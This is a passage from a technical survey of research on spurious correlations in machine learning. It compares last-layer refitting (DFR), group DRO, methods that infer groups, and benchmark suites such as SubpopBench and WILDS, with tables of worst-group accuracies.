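2. Remove the last layer and freeze the rest.
3. Take a held-out set with equally many examples from each group, and compute the network's features for each example.
4. Fit a new linear classifier to these features by logistic regression.

Kirichenko and colleagues took the held-out examples from the validation sets, which gives 133 images per group on Waterbirds. The network has 2,048 features, far more than the 532 images, so they added an ℓ1 penalty, which sets the weights of many features to exactly zero. They repeated the fit on ten random balanced subsets and averaged the weights. The results were close to those of group DRO:

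| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| DFR | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

DFR needs no group labels for the training set, but it does need them for the validation images, which it trains on. On Waterbirds, it learns from 133 waterbirds on land, while group DRO learns from 56, so its small lead there is weak evidence that it is the better algorithm. On CelebA, though, it comes close to group DRO with only 182 blond men, compared with 1,387 in the training set.

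### What robust training changes

DFR showed that ordinary features can be good enough, but group DRO might still learn better ones. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) tested this in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* by refitting the last layer of networks they had trained with different methods. On Waterbirds, refitting raised the ERM network's worst-group accuracy from 68.8% to 91.1%, while the group DRO network's fell slightly, from 90.6% to 90.0%. Across six datasets, including satellite photographs and chest X-rays, no robust training method beat ERM by more than one or two points after the refit.

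Refitting the last layer did not improve the best group DRO networks on the standard benchmarks, which suggests that their last layers were already close to optimal. It greatly improved networks from late in training, when worst-group accuracy had often collapsed. Long training had evidently made the last layer weight the features badly, but the features kept most of their information.

Izmailov and colleagues also conclude that strong regularisation penalties and early stopping mainly help the last layer. On CelebA, ERM without weight decay had the lowest worst-group accuracy of all the settings, about five points below the best, but it had the highest after the last layer was refitted.

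The choice of network and pretraining had a much larger effect on the features. On Waterbirds, CelebA and the satellite photographs, networks with higher average accuracy also tended to have higher worst-group accuracy after refitting. ConvNeXt, a newer image network with more extensive pretraining, did best, reaching 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA with ERM followed by DFR. The X-ray dataset, where the spurious attribute was a chest drain, did not fit the pattern, and refitting often brought no improvement.

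### Where the core features come from

It is tempting to conclude that ordinary training on biased data learns the core feature and merely gives it too little weight. On Waterbirds, however, the network may have learned to recognise birds before it saw the benchmark. Kirichenko and colleagues separated the two sources by leaving out either the pretraining or the training on the benchmark, then applying DFR:

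| Pretrained on ImageNet | Trained on the benchmark | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| Yes | No | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| No | Yes | 53.9% | 85.0% |

DFR relies almost entirely on features learned from ImageNet when it is applied to Waterbirds. Without pretraining, ordinary training on the dataset's 4,795 images produces features that are little use for recognising the birds, and reweighting cannot make up for that. Izmailov and colleagues found that a ConvNeXt network never trained on Waterbirds reached 94%, and note that its pretraining data included many of the same bird types as classes. They advise against using Waterbirds as a main measure of how well a method learns features.

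CelebA supports the conclusion much better. A network trained from random weights on only the biased training set scored 39.8% before its last layer was refitted and 85.0% after. With 162,770 photographs, ordinary training had therefore learned features that captured hair colour well enough to recognise most blond men.

A stronger correlation makes the core feature harder to recover. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small network from scratch on a five-class version of Coloured MNIST. Its worst-group accuracy was 94.5% without any correlation. When colour matched the class in 95% of the training images, ERM scored 40.8% and DFR scored 91.6%. At 99.5%, ERM scored zero and DFR scored 80.4%, and at 100%, DFR scored 77.3%. So the features still held a lot of information about the digit when the network's predictions did not reflect it, but less than they would have without the correlation.

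A successful refit does not prove that the network learned the core feature in its original training, because features learned for one purpose can suit another. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this with images that had a simple digit (0 or 1) in the top half and a harder object, which determined the label, in the bottom half. In one version, the object was a coat or a dress. As a control, they trained a network on the top halves alone, then refitted its last layer to classify the objects, and it reached 92.1% accuracy. A network trained on whole images did no better if the digit had matched the label every time, so the refit gave no evidence that this network had learned anything about clothes. When the digit matched in 95% or 99% of the images, the refitted network beat the control, which suggests that a few exceptions to the correlation were enough for it to learn about the object.

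### The limits of refitting

DFR works best with held-out data, not just balanced data. Kirichenko and colleagues also refitted the last layer on a balanced selection of the images that had trained the network. In a third version, they kept the minority groups out of the first stage of training and used them only for the refit:

| Data for the refit | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
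|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation set | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| Training set | 90.2% | 80.7% | 71.5% | 58.0% |
| Training set, minority groups new to the network | 89.9% | 89.0% | 73.0% | 66.5% |

Memorisation is a likely reason for the lower scores in the second row. If the network has memorised the incidental details of a photograph of a blond man, its features can look more reliable on that photograph than on one of a new blond man. Refitting then gives weight to features that work only on the training images. On CelebA, a network trained without any photographs of blond men scored 21.7% before refitting and 89.0% after, so the rare examples were more useful for weighting the features than for learning them. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, 2022) proposes a method based on a similar division, training the features on one part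 of the training data and the classifier on another.

Refitting the last layer also can't recover information that earlier layers have discarded. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that networks sometimes lose important attributes this way. They fit the new classifier to a selection of features from all layers and report significantly higher worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks.

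Refitting the last layer can change a network's behaviour much less than learning new features does, as an experiment with texture and shape showed. When an image has the shape of one object and the texture of another, networks trained on ImageNet usually classify it by texture. A standard network chose the shape in 21.4% of such cases. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34.0% by refitting the last layer on images with altered textures, while training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76.0% to 65.1% with refitting and to 60.3% with full training.

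The balanced set also determines which correlations DFR can correct. On Waterbirds, forest and lake backgrounds don't predict the label in this set, so DFR can reduce the network's reliance on them. If the network also relies on a feature such as lighting, and lighting predicts the label in every group of the balanced set, refitting should not reduce the weight on lighting. The new weights may also be wrong if the pictures within a group change.

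### Inferred groups in 2026

Methods without any group labels have improved a lot since GEORGE. Garg and colleagues build a tree-shaped classifier that begins with one branch for each class. After a round of training, each branch splits in two. Correctly classified examples go to an "easy" branch and misclassified ones to a "hard" branch, and the network trains again to predict the new branches. JTT also uses misclassification to separate examples, but this classifier keeps the branches after training, so it estimates a new image's group as well as its class. On Waterbirds, the hard branches received 82% of the landbirds on water and 74% of the waterbirds on land. On CelebA, they received 73% of the blond men.

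The method uses the settings that give the highest accuracy on the worst of its inferred groups. It reached 88.0% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA, compared with 76.2% and 53.7% for GEORGE. Garg and colleagues also list scores of 92.5% and 84.4% for ExMap, another method without group labels, which clusters heatmaps of the pixels that influenced each prediction. The CelebA figures are more informative because the standard Waterbirds validation set is artificially balanced. Group DRO's published 88.9% on CelebA is 2.8 points above the tree method's result, a difference of about five photographs of blond men.

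The tree did less well on a Coloured MNIST task in which 99.5% of the training images had their class's usual colour. It scored 72.9%, while GEORGE scored 76.4% and group DRO 78.5%. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on the spurious attribute being easier to learn than the core feature. If the minority examples are also easy to learn, the method can no longer identify them by their errors.

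Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) combine inferred groups with refitting in *ProME*. They compare each training example's features with the average features of its own class and of the other class. They split the examples at the median into those that fit their class well and those that fit badly, then train the network to rely on features that work in both halves. They save copies of the network throughout training, refit the last layer of each on group-labelled validation data, and keep the copy with the best worst-group accuracy after the refit. Choosing a copy before the refit could discard good features because of a bad last layer, as the experiments by Izmailov and colleagues would suggest.

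ProME averaged 87.0% worst-group accuracy across its benchmarks, compared with 83.9% for the best earlier method with the same access to group labels. Wang and colleagues took the earlier results from papers that used different training procedures, which may account for some of the three-point gain. ProME still uses labelled validation data twice, to refit the last layer and to choose the network.

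## Comparisons across many datasets, 2020 to 2026

Most of the evidence for group DRO and competing methods comes from Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. A method could outperform others on these datasets because it prevents reliance on spurious attributes in general, or only because it suits these datasets. To find out which, several teams have run many methods on many datasets under the same rules. The ranking of methods often changes from one dataset to the next.

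### DomainBed and WILDS

Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz released DomainBed in 2020 to compare methods for domain generalisation. Each dataset contains several domains, and researchers train a model on all but one and test it on the one they left out. In DomainNet, for example, the six domains are image styles such as photographs, paintings and clip art. According to Bell and colleagues, a main finding of the project is that ERM can be surprisingly robust with enough hyperparameter tuning. An apparent gain from a specialised method may therefore come from weak tuning of the ERM baseline, as Idrissi and colleagues later found on Waterbirds and CelebA.

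Results on WILDS, the collection by Koh and colleagues, also favour ERM on several shifts that arise in practice. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness From the Perspective of Pre-Training*, list these scores for networks with standard pretraining:

| Dataset | Measure | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Worst-group accuracy | 63.7% | 91.4% |
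| FMoW (land use in satellite images) | Accuracy in the worst region | 34.8% | 30.8% |
| Camelyon17 (tumours in tissue slides) | Accuracy at a new hospital | 70.8% | 68.4% |
| iWildCam (animals in camera-trap photographs) | Macro F1 at new cameras | 32.0 | 23.9 |

Macro F1 averages a score over all species, so rare animals count as much as common ones. Group DRO beat ERM by almost 28 points on Waterbirds but did worse on the other three datasets, although the Camelyon17 gap is well within the variation between runs. The test hospital in Camelyon17 and the test cameras in iWildCam are absent from training, so no mixture of the training hospitals or cameras covers them. This can't fully explain group DRO's worse results, because all five FMoW regions appear in the training data.

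The size of these losses depends on the setup. Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned seven pretrained networks with each method. On average, group DRO beat ERM with data augmentation (random changes to the training images) by 5.5 points on Waterbirds, but by only 0.3 points on each of FMoW and Camelyon17. Their version of ERM sampled all groups equally often, which probably narrowed the gap on Waterbirds.

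*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) offers an explanation for this pattern, based on a theory of when a learner can remove a spurious feature. In Waterbirds, CelebA and Coloured MNIST, the spurious signal is simple and shifts strongly, which favours methods that use groups, whereas the shifts in DomainBed are subtler and involve many features. This explanation is an interpretation of earlier results and does not test them separately.

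### SubpopBench and its four types of shift

SubpopBench, the comparison by Yang and colleagues, covers 20 methods and 12 datasets: six of images, two of text and four of medical data. It starts from a formula for the probability of a label y, given an input with core features x_core and attributes a:

P(y | x) = [P(x_core | y) / P(x_core)] × [P(a | y, x_core) / P(a | x_core)] × P(y)

The formula has one factor for the core features, one for the attributes and one for how common the label is. Yang and colleagues assume that the relationship between core features and labels stays the same in use. Errors then come from the attribute factor or the label factor, and they define four types of shift accordingly:

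| Type of shift | In the training data | In the test data | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | An attribute is much more common with one label than the core features alone would imply | It is not | Water appears mostly behind waterbirds |
| Attribute imbalance | One attribute value is much rarer than another, for every label | Both are equally common | Few birds of either kind appear at night |
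| Class imbalance | One label is much rarer than another | Both are equally common | Waterbirds make up 23% of the birds |
| Attribute generalisation | An attribute value never occurs | It occurs | A duck stands on a city street |

A dataset can contain several of these at once. Waterbirds, for instance, combines a spurious correlation with class imbalance.

For each method and dataset, Yang and colleagues tried 16 random combinations of hyperparameters, chose the best on validation data and repeated it with three random seeds. They also varied whether the training and validation sets had attribute labels. In total, they trained over 10,000 models. Their main results are for the hardest setting, in which neither set has attribute labels. Methods that need groups then treat each class as a group, so group DRO protects the worst class instead of the worst combination of class and attribute.

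The table gives worst-group test accuracies in this setting for seven of the datasets and the average over all twelve. CRT (classifier retraining) trains a network normally, then refits its last layer on class-balanced data. DFR also refits the last layer.

| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO, by class | CRT | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 73.1% | 76.3% | 89.0% |
| CelebA | 57.6% | 68.3% | 69.6% | 73.7% |
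| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 41.7% | 74.7% | 74.6% | 75.8% |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) | 68.6% | 67.4% | 68.1% | 67.1% |
| ImageNetBG (unseen attributes) | 76.8% | 76.4% | 78.2% | 74.4% |
| NICO++ (unseen attributes) | 35.0% | 31.1% | 33.3% | 38.0% |
| Living17 (unseen attributes) | 27.7% | 31.1% | 31.1% | 26.3% |
| Average over all twelve | 59.9% | 64.5% | 66.1% | 66.2% |

Yang and colleagues sorted the datasets by their dominant type of shift. Existing methods consistently beat ERM on spurious correlations and class imbalance. They improved little on it under attribute imbalance and tended to do worse than ERM when attributes were missing from training.

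DFR's 89.0% on Waterbirds may be partly due to the benchmark's artificially balanced validation set. DFR normally refits the last layer on the validation set. If it did so here, balancing the classes also balanced the groups, so the method benefited from group information without receiving group labels.

A further experiment tested which part of the network balancing improves. Yang and colleagues trained the features and the last layer separately, using either ordinary sampling, balanced sampling or reweighting for each. The changes in worst-group accuracy relative to ERM were:

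| What they balanced | Spurious correlation | Attribute imbalance | Class imbalance | Unseen attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training of the features | −0.3% | +1.1% | −0.2% | −0.4% |
| Training of the last layer | +8.1% | 0.0% | +11.9% | −0.4% |

The results for spurious correlations agree with the finding by Izmailov and colleagues that ordinary training already learns good enough features. But that finding doesn't extend to attribute imbalance, where only changes to the features helped. Neither kind of balancing helped with unseen attributes, as one would expect if the training data contain nothing to rebalance.

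### Worst-class accuracy and the cost in precision

A developer without group labels still has to decide when to stop training. Yang and colleagues compared several rules for this decision on six datasets. Choosing the model with the best overall accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy 15.0 points lower on average than choosing by worst-group accuracy itself, and 30.9 points lower on CheXpert. Choosing by worst-class accuracy, which needs no attribute labels, gave a result only 1.8 points lower.

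This rule works well when the worst group belongs to a rare class, as blond men do in CelebA, though even there it lost 5.0 points. It can also fail completely. At the training proportions, the background-only classifier for Waterbirds has a worst-class accuracy of 95% and a worst-group accuracy of zero.

Worst-group accuracy also leaves out some kinds of error. Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision. Precision is the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and treat the ill and the healthy as the two groups:

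| Model | Ill patients it flags | Healthy patients it clears | Worst-group accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 20 of 50 | 931 of 950 | 40% | 51% |
| Eager | 40 of 50 | 760 of 950 | 80% | 17% |

The eager model doubles worst-group accuracy, but five in six of its alarms are false. Which model is better depends on how bad it is to miss a patient compared with ordering a needless follow-up, and worst-group accuracy doesn't measure that.

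### Benchmarks that disagree

Bell and colleagues used the published SubpopBench results to test whether the same methods do well on different benchmarks. For each pair of datasets, they calculated the correlation between the methods' worst-group accuracies. The correlation was weakly positive for Waterbirds and CelebA but negative for Waterbirds and NICO++, so methods that did well on Waterbirds tended to do badly on NICO++. DFR, for example, was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++. Results were similarly inconsistent across the WILDS datasets.

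The DFR example is less reliable than it looks, because DFR has the highest NICO++ score in the SubpopBench results without attribute labels. Its score of 38.0% has a standard deviation of 3.8 points between runs. NICO++ has 60 classes and six attribute values, which allow 360 groups, but only 17,483 test images, or about 49 per group. An accuracy of 35% on a group of that size has a standard error of nearly seven points, while the methods' scores on NICO++ have a standard deviation of only 5.8 points. Some of the disagreement between NICO++ and Waterbirds could therefore be noise.

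Real disagreement is also possible without a fault in either benchmark, since one may test a spurious correlation and the other something else. Bell and colleagues therefore propose three properties of a valid benchmark for spurious correlations:

- **ERM failure.** A model trained with ERM should do much worse on some groups than on others. They measure this by the standard deviation of its accuracies across groups.
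- **Discriminative power.** Different methods should get different scores. The measure is the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.
- **Convergent validity.** A benchmark should agree most with other benchmarks that pose a similar problem.

Testing convergent validity requires a measure of what problem a benchmark poses. Researchers often use the mutual information between attribute and label, which captures how strongly the two go together. But a strong correlation does no harm if the model can't detect the attribute. A network that sees only grey images, for example, can't use the colours in Coloured MNIST. Bell and colleagues therefore wanted a measure that also reflects how easily a model learns the attribute and the intended task. They call it K:

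K = log [ P(Y | X, M_RW) / P(Y | X, M_ERM) ]

Here X and Y are the test inputs and labels of the worst group. M_ERM is a model trained with ERM, and M_RW is the same kind of model trained with each example weighted inversely to the size of its group. Suppose the worst group were a single photograph of a blond man. If the ERM model gives "blond" a probability of 0.1 and the reweighted model gives it 0.6, K is log 6, or about 1.8. A high K means discouraging the model from using the spurious attribute helps a lot, and a K near zero means it makes little difference.

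K worked as intended in several checks by Bell and colleagues. It rose when they strengthened the correlation in Waterbirds or CelebA, and fell when they added noise to the Waterbirds backgrounds. They also built two datasets to test it. Citybirds replaces the land and water in Waterbirds with urban and rural scenes, and has the same K as Waterbirds. Animals vs. Plants uses photographs from Europe and Asia in which the continent is hard to detect, and has a low K.

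To score convergent validity, they plotted each benchmark's agreement with the others against their difference in K. If benchmarks with similar K agree more, the line slopes downwards, and a steeper slope gives a higher score.

| Benchmark | K | ERM failure | Discriminative power | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.5 | 22.9 | 0.33 |
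| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.6 | 11.0 | 0.41 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.4 | 8.1 | 0.30 |
| Coloured MNIST | 0.80 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 0.24 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.5 | 3.0 | −0.01 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |

Bell and colleagues conclude that ImageNetBG fails all three tests, and that MultiNLI and Animals vs. Plants fail on convergent validity. NICO++ has the lowest K, at −0.47, so spurious correlation is probably not its main difficulty. This is a better explanation than a defect in the methods for why its results differ from those on Waterbirds.

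The result for MultiNLI is open to question. Bell and colleagues note that K depends on the model, so a K from BERT isn't comparable with one from an image network. CivilComments is the only other text dataset in the table, so MultiNLI's K can be compared only with that one. The negative K is consistent with earlier experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, in which upweighting the rare groups did worse than ERM on MultiNLI. The weakness of reweighting probably doesn't explain the negative K, because Bell and colleagues report almost identical results when they calculate K with group DRO, which did much better on MultiNLI in the earlier experiments.

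All three tests also need group labels, so they can't assess a benchmark whose spurious attribute nobody has identified. An outlier can inflate a standard deviation. Bell and colleagues stress that passing a test as they implemented it isn't the same as having the property. The cut-offs are also a matter of judgement. On discriminative power, Animals vs. Plants passes with 2.96, while ImageNetBG fails with 2.16.

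### Choosing a method for a new dataset

The four methods that combined high worst-group accuracy with low variation across the benchmarks were CRT, reweighting, resampling (drawing rare examples more often) and group DRO. Much of the remaining variation in their scores followed K, so how well even these methods work depends on the kind of problem.

Bell and colleagues then compared three ways of choosing a method for a new dataset. The usual way is to take the method with the best average over all benchmarks, which was group DRO. Averaging only over the valid benchmarks selected resampling instead. Their own proposal is to calculate K for the new dataset, find the valid benchmark with the closest K, and use whichever method did best on it. They tested this by treating each dataset in turn as the new one:

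| New dataset | Best on average (group DRO) | Best on valid benchmarks (resampling) | Best on the closest benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 87.2% | 85.4% | 87.4% |
| CheXpert | 71.8% | 74.2% | 74.0% |
| Citybirds | 89.5% | 88.2% | 88.5% |
| Coloured MNIST | 70.8% | 71.0% | 71.1% |
| MetaShift | 75.9% | 80.0% | 72.3% |
| NICO++ | 33.3% | 35.6% | 35.6% |
| Waterbirds | 84.8% | 85.6% | 86.7% |
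| Dollar Street | 58.7% | 58.8% | 59.3% |

Choosing a method by the closest benchmark gave the best result, or tied for it, on five of the eight datasets. The gains were small, though, and the one bad choice, on MetaShift, scored 7.7 points below resampling. The closest-benchmark rule averaged 71.8% over the eight datasets, compared with 71.5% for group DRO and 72.3% for resampling. These figures don't show that matching by K beats using a steady method.

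K is also useful for Dollar Street, a dataset of photographs of household objects from around the world. Image classifiers do worse on the photographs from non-Western regions. K is low on this dataset, and the three selected methods are within 0.6 points of each other. Bell and colleagues question whether methods for spurious correlations, such as group DRO, are the right remedy for this bias.

### More groups and slower shortcuts

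Most of these benchmarks have few groups and a spurious attribute that networks learn early in training. Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023) tested harder cases in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*. They compared eight methods with ERM on five image datasets and trained over 5,000 models. As in SubpopBench, they tried 16 random hyperparameter combinations for each method, but their validation set had group labels.

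Two of the datasets are new. SpuCoAnimals has four classes (landbirds, waterbirds, small dogs and big dogs), each with a typical background. In SpuCoSun, the scene determines the label and an object in front of it is the spurious attribute, which reverses their roles in Waterbirds. Its 16 groups combine four types of scene with four types of object, and 98.5% of the images in each class contain the same type of object.

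The table gives worst-group accuracies for ERM and five of the methods. SPARE infers groups by clustering a network's outputs early in training. Group balancing samples all groups equally often. PDE (progressive data expansion) starts with a small balanced set and gradually adds the rest of the data.

| Method | Waterbirds (4 groups) | CelebA (4) | UrbanCars (8) | SpuCoAnimals (8) | SpuCoSun (16) |
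|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 80.1% | 78.7% | 56.8% | 39.0% | 29.3% |
| SPARE | 91.6% | 86.5% | 80.5% | 61.6% | 62.2% |
| DFR | 90.6% | 89.1% | 81.9% | 66.5% | 67.3% |
| Group balancing | 88.1% | 88.6% | 82.7% | 69.9% | 69.9% |
| Group DRO | 85.7% | 89.4% | 78.9% | 67.1% | 65.5% |
| PDE | 90.3% | 91.0% | 84.3% | 70.1% | 67.6% |

SPARE performed best on Waterbirds but much worse than group balancing on the two new datasets. Group balancing also beat group DRO on every dataset except CelebA. Joshi and colleagues suggest that group DRO's changing weights make training harder when there are many groups. On SpuCoSun, group DRO gave very different weights to equally sized minority groups within the same class, which may have led it to overfit some of them.

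Averaged over the methods, the gap between average and worst-group accuracy grew from at most 5 points with four groups to 18 points with sixteen. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a controlled comparison, because the datasets differ in many other ways.

A controlled experiment compared two versions of SpuCoSun to test the effect of how quickly a network learns the spurious attribute. In the easier version, each type of object is always the same thing, such as a golf ball for sports equipment. In the standard version, it can be a golf ball, a basketball or a tennis ball, which takes longer to learn. The images are otherwise identical. With the slower attribute, worst-group accuracy rose from 21.9% to 29.3% for ERM and from 64.4% to 69.9% for group balancing, but fell from 63.5% to 55.8% for JTT, which infers groups from early mistakes. When the attribute is slow to learn, the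 network partly uses the core features from the start, so its early mistakes no longer identify the minority groups. A method that infers groups can therefore look strong on Waterbirds because land and water are easy to tell apart.

Hyperparameters mattered at least as much as the choice of method. With the worst settings in the ranges Joshi and colleagues searched, methods reached at most 30% of the worst-group accuracy they had with the best settings. On UrbanCars, which has more than one spurious attribute, careful tuning improved on the same methods' published results by 23% on average. Joshi and colleagues also show that better tuning can greatly reduce a problem suggested by those earlier results, that reducing reliance on one attribute increases reliance on the other.

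Tuning takes about 100 times as much computation for methods that infer groups, since each setting requires inferring the groups and then training another network. Joshi and colleagues propose checking the inferred groups directly against the labelled validation set, because more accurate groups generally led to higher worst-group accuracy. This reduces the computation but still requires group labels.

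### Very small minority groups

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested methods under conditions closer to those of a hospital with little data. Most of its datasets have 800 training and 200 validation images, with the same correlation in both. Each minority group has eight training images and two validation images. Some versions have a minority group in both classes and others in only one.

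Delzer and Bender first trained a small network from random weights on each of nine dataset versions, then applied five methods to correct it. The datasets include artificial squares on light or dark backgrounds, two CelebA tasks and Camelyon17, whose slides differ in colour between hospitals. They also include a real medical dataset of ovarian follicles, in which size correlates with maturity.

Group DRO and DFR served as the established methods. The other three came from research on explaining what networks use. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC find the direction in a network's features that represents the spurious attribute. P-ClArC then removes that direction, while RR-ClArC penalises the network for being sensitive to it. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) generates altered versions of the images that change the network's prediction. If a teacher judges that the correct label is still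 the same, the altered image joins the training set with that label. Averaging the published scores over the nine versions gives:

| Method | Average accuracy over groups | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| DFR | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| CFKD | 84.1% | 63.4% |

CFKD had the highest average accuracy over groups on six of the nine versions. Bender is also one of CFKD's developers, and the setup gave the method some advantages. A network trained on balanced data stood in for a human expert as CFKD's teacher, and it supplied information that the other methods lacked. Group DRO started from a network that usually already fitted every training image, so it had little loss left to reduce. DFR had no held-out data and mostly refitted the last layer on 32 images that the network had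 already learned. The comparison is useful evidence about correcting an existing network with very little data, but weaker evidence about group DRO as people normally use it.

Again, no method was best in every case. On the version of Camelyon17 with one minority group, CFKD lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%, while group DRO raised it to 75.6%. Delzer and Bender examined the altered slides and could not work out why CFKD had failed.

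They also found that model selection became unreliable. With two validation images in a minority group, the measured accuracy on that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. One error changes the average over four groups by 12.5 points, so a search over many settings can easily find one that gets both images right by luck. On the follicle data, for example, validation selected a P-ClArC model that scored 76.6% in testing, although another setting would have scored 81.1%. This problem affected methods with few hyperparameters less, which probably helped group DRO give fairly consistent results.

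These conditions also made it hard to obtain group labels automatically. Delzer and Bender tried SpRAy, which clusters heatmaps of the pixels that influenced a network's predictions. It worked almost perfectly on the artificial squares but produced no usable groups on the CelebA hair-colour task, where its clusters often reflected background colour instead of gender.

### What an average over benchmarks can tell a user

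An average across datasets is useful for ruling out methods that fail often and for finding steady ones such as resampling, but much less useful for predicting the result on one new dataset. In the SubpopBench results without attribute labels, DFR's average is 6.3 points higher than ERM's. The whole lead comes from Waterbirds, CelebA and two sets of chest X-rays, CheXpert and CXRMultisite. On the other eight datasets, DFR averages 0.6 points worse than ERM.

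Two methods can also have nearly the same average but do well on different datasets. CRT and DFR differ by only 0.1 points on average over the twelve datasets, but DFR leads by 12.7 points on Waterbirds and CRT leads by 4.8 on Living17. CRT also beats ERM on nine datasets, compared with six for DFR. A user might prefer DFR if they expect a strong spurious correlation and CRT if they know little about the coming shift.

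A single dataset can even decide the ranking. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) compares ERM with backdoor adjustment, a method for data in which a hidden factor, such as the hospital that wrote a note, affects both the text and the label. With default settings, the worst-group accuracies were:

| Dataset | ERM | Backdoor adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | 51% | 38% |
| HateSpeech | 51% | 53% |
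| MIMIC-SubpopBench | 28% | 39% |
| MultiNLI | 36% | 33% |
| SHAC | 83% | 52% |

ERM's average over the five datasets is about seven points higher than backdoor adjustment's, but less than one point higher without SHAC. Whoever assembles the benchmark chooses whether to include SHAC, and that choice has nothing to do with the user's own data. On MIMIC-SubpopBench, backdoor adjustment is clearly better than ERM.

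The average score on a suite also depends on its mix of shifts. In nine of the twelve SubpopBench datasets, every test attribute also occurs in training, and these datasets dominate the average. The other three contain attributes unseen in training, so they are more relevant to a user who expects new backgrounds or equipment. On average across those three, ERM scores 46.5%, DFR and class-based group DRO both score 46.2%, and CRT scores 47.5%.

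## Whether ordinary accuracy predicts robustness, 2021 to 2025

Specialised training methods may help so little on datasets with unseen attributes because the problem they solve is rare in natural data. If networks relied on harmful shortcuts, higher accuracy on data like the training set should often come with lower accuracy elsewhere. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found that it came with higher accuracy elsewhere across thousands of models, which is the best argument that special robust training is unnecessary. Later researchers replied that the pattern depends on which models and test examples one compares.

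### The case for ordinary training

Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to modern neural networks. They tested each model on held-out data from its training distribution and on data from a different one, then plotted one accuracy against the other. Both axes use the probit transform, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which turns accuracies of 50%, 84% and 98% into 0, 1 and 2. On these axes, the models often fell almost exactly on a straight line. The table gives R², the share of the variation in transformed OOD accuracy that the line accounts for:

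| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a new test set built in the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, pictures of the same classes from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a new test set built in the same way | 219 | 0.996 |
| FMoW | Later satellite images | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam | New camera traps, pretrained models | 66 | 0.881 |
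| iWildCam | New camera traps, models trained from random weights | 63 | 0.536 |

Accuracy on the line implies that the better model on familiar data is also the better model on unfamiliar data, but a model's accuracy can still differ between the two. If the line has a slope of 1 and lies one unit below the diagonal, a model with 98% accuracy in distribution has 84% out of distribution, and a model with 84% has 50%.

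Changing the regularisation, model size, training time or amount of training data moved models along the line but not off it. Miller and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which adversarial training, data augmentation and distributionally robust optimisation did not improve on ERM under several natural shifts. They argue that a robustness method should lift a model above the line, since a developer can move a model up the line just by improving its ordinary accuracy.

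If the line holds, developers can also avoid most of the difficulties of group DRO. They can choose the model with the highest accuracy on ordinary validation data, without needing group labels or having to guess which attribute is spurious. A line that holds for one shift often holds for similar ones.

Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory of why lines appear. Each class is a round cloud of points, and the shift rescales the clouds and moves their centres in a random direction. In many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the weights of any given linear classifier, so the move hardly affects its predictions. The rescaling multiplies every classifier's probit accuracy by the same factor, which produces a line. If there are 100,000 dimensions and the clouds move by half their standard deviation without changing their spread, then by the theorem the deviation from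 the line is below 0.005 units with 95% probability.

The theory requires the direction of the shift to be independent of the classifiers. If an adversary who knows the classifiers picks the direction, the relation can be far from linear. Reversing a spurious correlation resembles an adversary's choice more than a random one, because it moves the data along a feature the classifiers have learned to use.

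Some shifts did not produce a linear trend between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. The clearest exception among natural shifts was Camelyon17, a tumour dataset with an unseen test hospital, where models with 95% in-distribution accuracy ranged from about 50% to 95% at the new hospital. Miller and colleagues therefore did not recommend working only on in-distribution accuracy. Wenzel and colleagues (2022), however, found no trade-off between accuracy and robustness in a large study, and advised practitioners who want robustness to focus on reducing in-distribution error. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) quote and dispute this advice in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*.

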